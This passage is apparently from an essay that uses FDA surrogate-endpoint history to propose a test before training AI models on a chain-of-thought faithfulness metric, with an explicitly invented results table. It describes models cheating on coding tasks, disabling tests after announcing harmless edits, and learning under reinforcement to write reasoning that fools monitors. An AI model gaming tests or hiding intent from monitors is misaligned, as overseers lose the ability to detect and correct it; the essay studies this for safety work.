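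The condition on the original approval also had a weakness, because Genentech could have met it with either longer survival or another delay in progression as large as the first. A confirmatory trial can't show whether a surrogate is valid if a good result on the surrogate counts as proof. If AVADO and RIBBON1 had repeated the 5.5-month delay, bevacizumab could have kept its approval without any evidence that it helped women live longer.

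### Audits of surrogates already in use

The FDA grants accelerated approval expecting better evidence later, but that evidence often doesn't arrive. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. After at least five years, the FDA had converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval, but only 43% of the 46 had shown a benefit. The abstract of *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* defines benefit as longer survival or better quality of life. By these figures, at least nine of the 29 converted approvals had shown neither.

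Many surrogates outside cancer also have weak support. Joshua Wallach's team at Emory University reviewed the evidence for 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for 32 chronic diseases. According to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*, the team found no meta-analysis of trials for 59% of the surrogates, and few of the others had strong evidence.

A surrogate can also become established without anyone confirming it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016 because it slightly raised a muscle protein called dystrophin. The FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, although no completed study had confirmed a benefit to patients. The memo points out that companies have little reason to run a study that might discredit a surrogate they rely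 on. It proposes that the FDA review its list yearly and retire surrogates that fail.

Waiting also has drawbacks, so these audits don't show that accelerated approval was a mistake. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues weighed early access against waiting in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. Naci concluded that early access can save lives but that most of the drugs offered little or no survival benefit. ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* reports costs ranging from $26,000 per year of life gained for melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for some breast cancer drugs.

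### The 2024 reporting standards

Researchers have also tried to make trials more open about their use of surrogates. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, list nine items that researchers should include in a trial's plan. Their companion paper, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, has 11 items for the published results. Together, the checklists require researchers to:

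- state that the main outcome is a surrogate, and name the outcome it replaces;
- explain why they used a surrogate, which others they considered and why they chose this one;
- give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment, disease and population, or admit that there is none;
- state whether the trial is large enough to show an effect on the surrogate that would predict a real benefit;
- discuss whether the trial could miss harms because it is small or short;
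- explain how they will check the result against the true outcome;
- state whether and how they told participants that the trial would measure a surrogate.

The authors couldn't find a published trial that met the last requirement, so they had to adapt an example.

Evidence that a measure tracks an outcome may not hold for a different kind of intervention. A meta-analysis of 123 drug trials, with 613,815 participants, showed that larger falls in blood pressure went with fewer strokes and deaths. Researchers testing renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys, would need more evidence before assuming that the same fall in blood pressure would bring the same benefit.

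The checklists cover only reporting. A trial team can meet every item by stating that no evidence supports its surrogate, and then use the surrogate anyway. A developer deciding whether to train on a metric needs a test that can rule the metric out.

### A procedure for a faithfulness metric

The following procedure is an inference from the medical rules and training experiments described earlier, not an established standard. To illustrate it, we use an invented metric called the *announcement score*, the share of a coding model's file edits that its CoT announced in advance. Suppose that in existing models, monitors catch more cheating when this score is high, so a developer wants to reward high scores in training.

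Before training, the developer names the true outcome and the permitted use. The true outcome here is the share of cheating solutions that a monitor catches, with false alarms held at 5% or less. The permitted use is a reward of a specified size, on coding tasks, for one family of models. Fixing both in advance prevents the developer from later accepting a higher announcement score as proof of success, as the FDA could have done with tumor progression. The developer should also list the other metrics they considered, because if they tried six unrelated metrics that had no real effect, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would pass a test with a 5% error rate.

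The developer sets aside a monitor from a different model family and coding tasks with no honest solution, and uses neither to adjust the reward. These held-out measures guard against a flaw that the metric and the check share. For example, a model might announce that it will "update the tests to match the new behavior" and then disable them. If the metric and the monitor both take the announcement as accurate, neither will detect the problem. Anyone who judges CoTs by hand shouldn't know which model wrote them.

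**The developer trains several models on the metric, using different methods and levels of pressure.** A single run could miss a harm that appears only with another method or under stronger pressure. Three starting models, two methods and three levels of pressure make 18 runs. Training each starting model by each method without the metric adds six controls.

Suppose the results are as follows, with each row averaging three starting models and comparing them with their controls:

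| Training method | Strength | Change in announcement score | Change in share of cheating caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating high-scoring CoTs | Light | +8 points | +5 points |
| Imitating high-scoring CoTs | Medium | +15 | +9 |
| Imitating high-scoring CoTs | Heavy | +22 | +14 |
| Reinforcement learning | Light | +10 | +6 |
| Reinforcement learning | Medium | +25 | +4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Heavy | +40 | −18 |

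Before training on a metric, a developer can estimate the trial-level association, which is how well effects on the metric predict effects on the true outcome. With imitation, each extra point on the score is associated with catching about 0.6 points more cheating. With reinforcement learning, the gain in detection shrinks as the score rises and then becomes a large loss. A developer who looked only at the average of all six rows would see detection improve by about 3 points and might approve both methods. Estimating the association guards against treating a high score as a success when the association is weak or negative.

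The developer could reasonably permit imitation up to a 22-point rise and refuse reinforcement learning. But nine imitation runs from three starting models are not much evidence. With nine runs, the correlation would have to be about 0.97 to meet the German standard for a reliable surrogate, so the announcement score is closer to a "reasonably likely" surrogate than a validated one. The developer could use it on one production model, with the confirmatory measurements ready before training begins.

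A stopping rule guards against training past the point where the metric stops working. Training stops if the score rises by more than 22 points, the largest rise tested with imitation, or if the monitor catches clearly less cheating than it does in the control. The developer has to use some of the held-out tasks for these checks and keep the rest for one final test. Otherwise, they would be choosing when to stop with the same measure they later use to judge the result.

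For these checks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of cheating caught, the developer needs about 290 cheating solutions from each model. If the trained model rarely cheats, there may be too few cheating solutions to judge, and the developer shouldn't count that as a pass. The early end of E2100 also suggests that the developer should stop early for harm but not declare success early.

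A developer who finds that training has damaged a model can return to a copy saved before the damage. Korbak and colleagues recommend considering this when monitorability falls during training. But restoring the saved copy won't repair other models that have already been trained on the damaged model's transcripts.

**Developers should repeat the test when the model or the training method changes.** Permission to train on the metric should expire with each new model generation, even if nobody has found a problem. This guards against relying on an old result, as the FDA did when it approved three more dystrophin drugs on an unconfirmed surrogate.

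The procedure takes 24 training runs before the production run, so most developers would probably use small models for them. But a large model may learn ways to satisfy the metric that no small model learned. The stopping rule therefore matters most, because it is the only part of the procedure that tests the production model.

Published experiments address parts of this decision. Sun and colleagues trained three models by two methods but had no true outcome to compare with the metrics. Anwar and colleagues used hidden coding tests at five settings, but all from one starting model. After accidentally grading the CoT, OpenAI varied the pressure on it to test for damage, not to validate a training target. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. That would help people judge a model, but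 it doesn't set a test that a metric must pass before it is added to the reward.

### Whether to train the chain of thought at all

Some developers would reject the procedure because they want to keep the CoT out of the reward entirely, as OpenAI aims to do. When training rewards only the final answer, a model gains little by making its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues compare such a CoT to the model's internal activations, which can contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Once the reward depends on the CoT, a CoT with no sign of misbehavior could come from a well-behaved model or from one that has learned to write what gets rewarded.

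This policy depends partly on the CoT staying informative when developers don't train on it directly. OpenAI's November 2026 findings and the decline it reported for GPT-6 Astra are evidence against that, although the AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful. The policy also depends on direct training damaging the CoT more than ordinary training does. The evidence for this is strong when the reward penalizes signs of misbehavior, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but much weaker when the reward favors informative CoTs.

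Developers must also be able to follow the policy. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that this is difficult, and preventing such accidents wouldn't remove all the training pressure on the CoT. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce the CoT and the final output, so training the output to look good can change the CoT too. If human raters see the CoT, it can also influence their preferences, which then shape the reward even when the grader never sees a CoT.

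The case for training depends on different assumptions. The decline must be real and hard to prevent in other ways, training must make CoTs more informative about behavior that nobody tested, and the gains must survive later training. The best evidence so far is the sharp fall in undetected cheating in Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment, but the experiment began with a small model taught to fool a monitor, and it doesn't show whether the gains would last.

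Korbak and colleagues take a position between the two. They warn about supervising the CoT but find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some kinds of supervision could make models much better aligned, in which case a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability. They caution that an unconditional promise to preserve CoTs in their current form could rule out such methods.

The two sides could agree on experiments with models that nobody plans to deploy. They disagree mainly about production models, where the decision to train should depend on how much monitoring ability could be lost. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating in an untrained model, and training is equally likely to raise this to 95% or lower it to 30%. The average is about 63%, so the developer should not train on the CoT. If the monitor initially catches only 30%, and training is equally likely to raise this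 to 70% or lower it to 10%, the average is 40% and training looks worthwhile. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases for a similar reason.

These averages leave out the harm from not knowing which result occurred. A developer who mistakes 10% for 70% will trust a monitor that misses nearly everything. Someone therefore has to build the held-out measures while the CoT is still informative enough to help check that they work.
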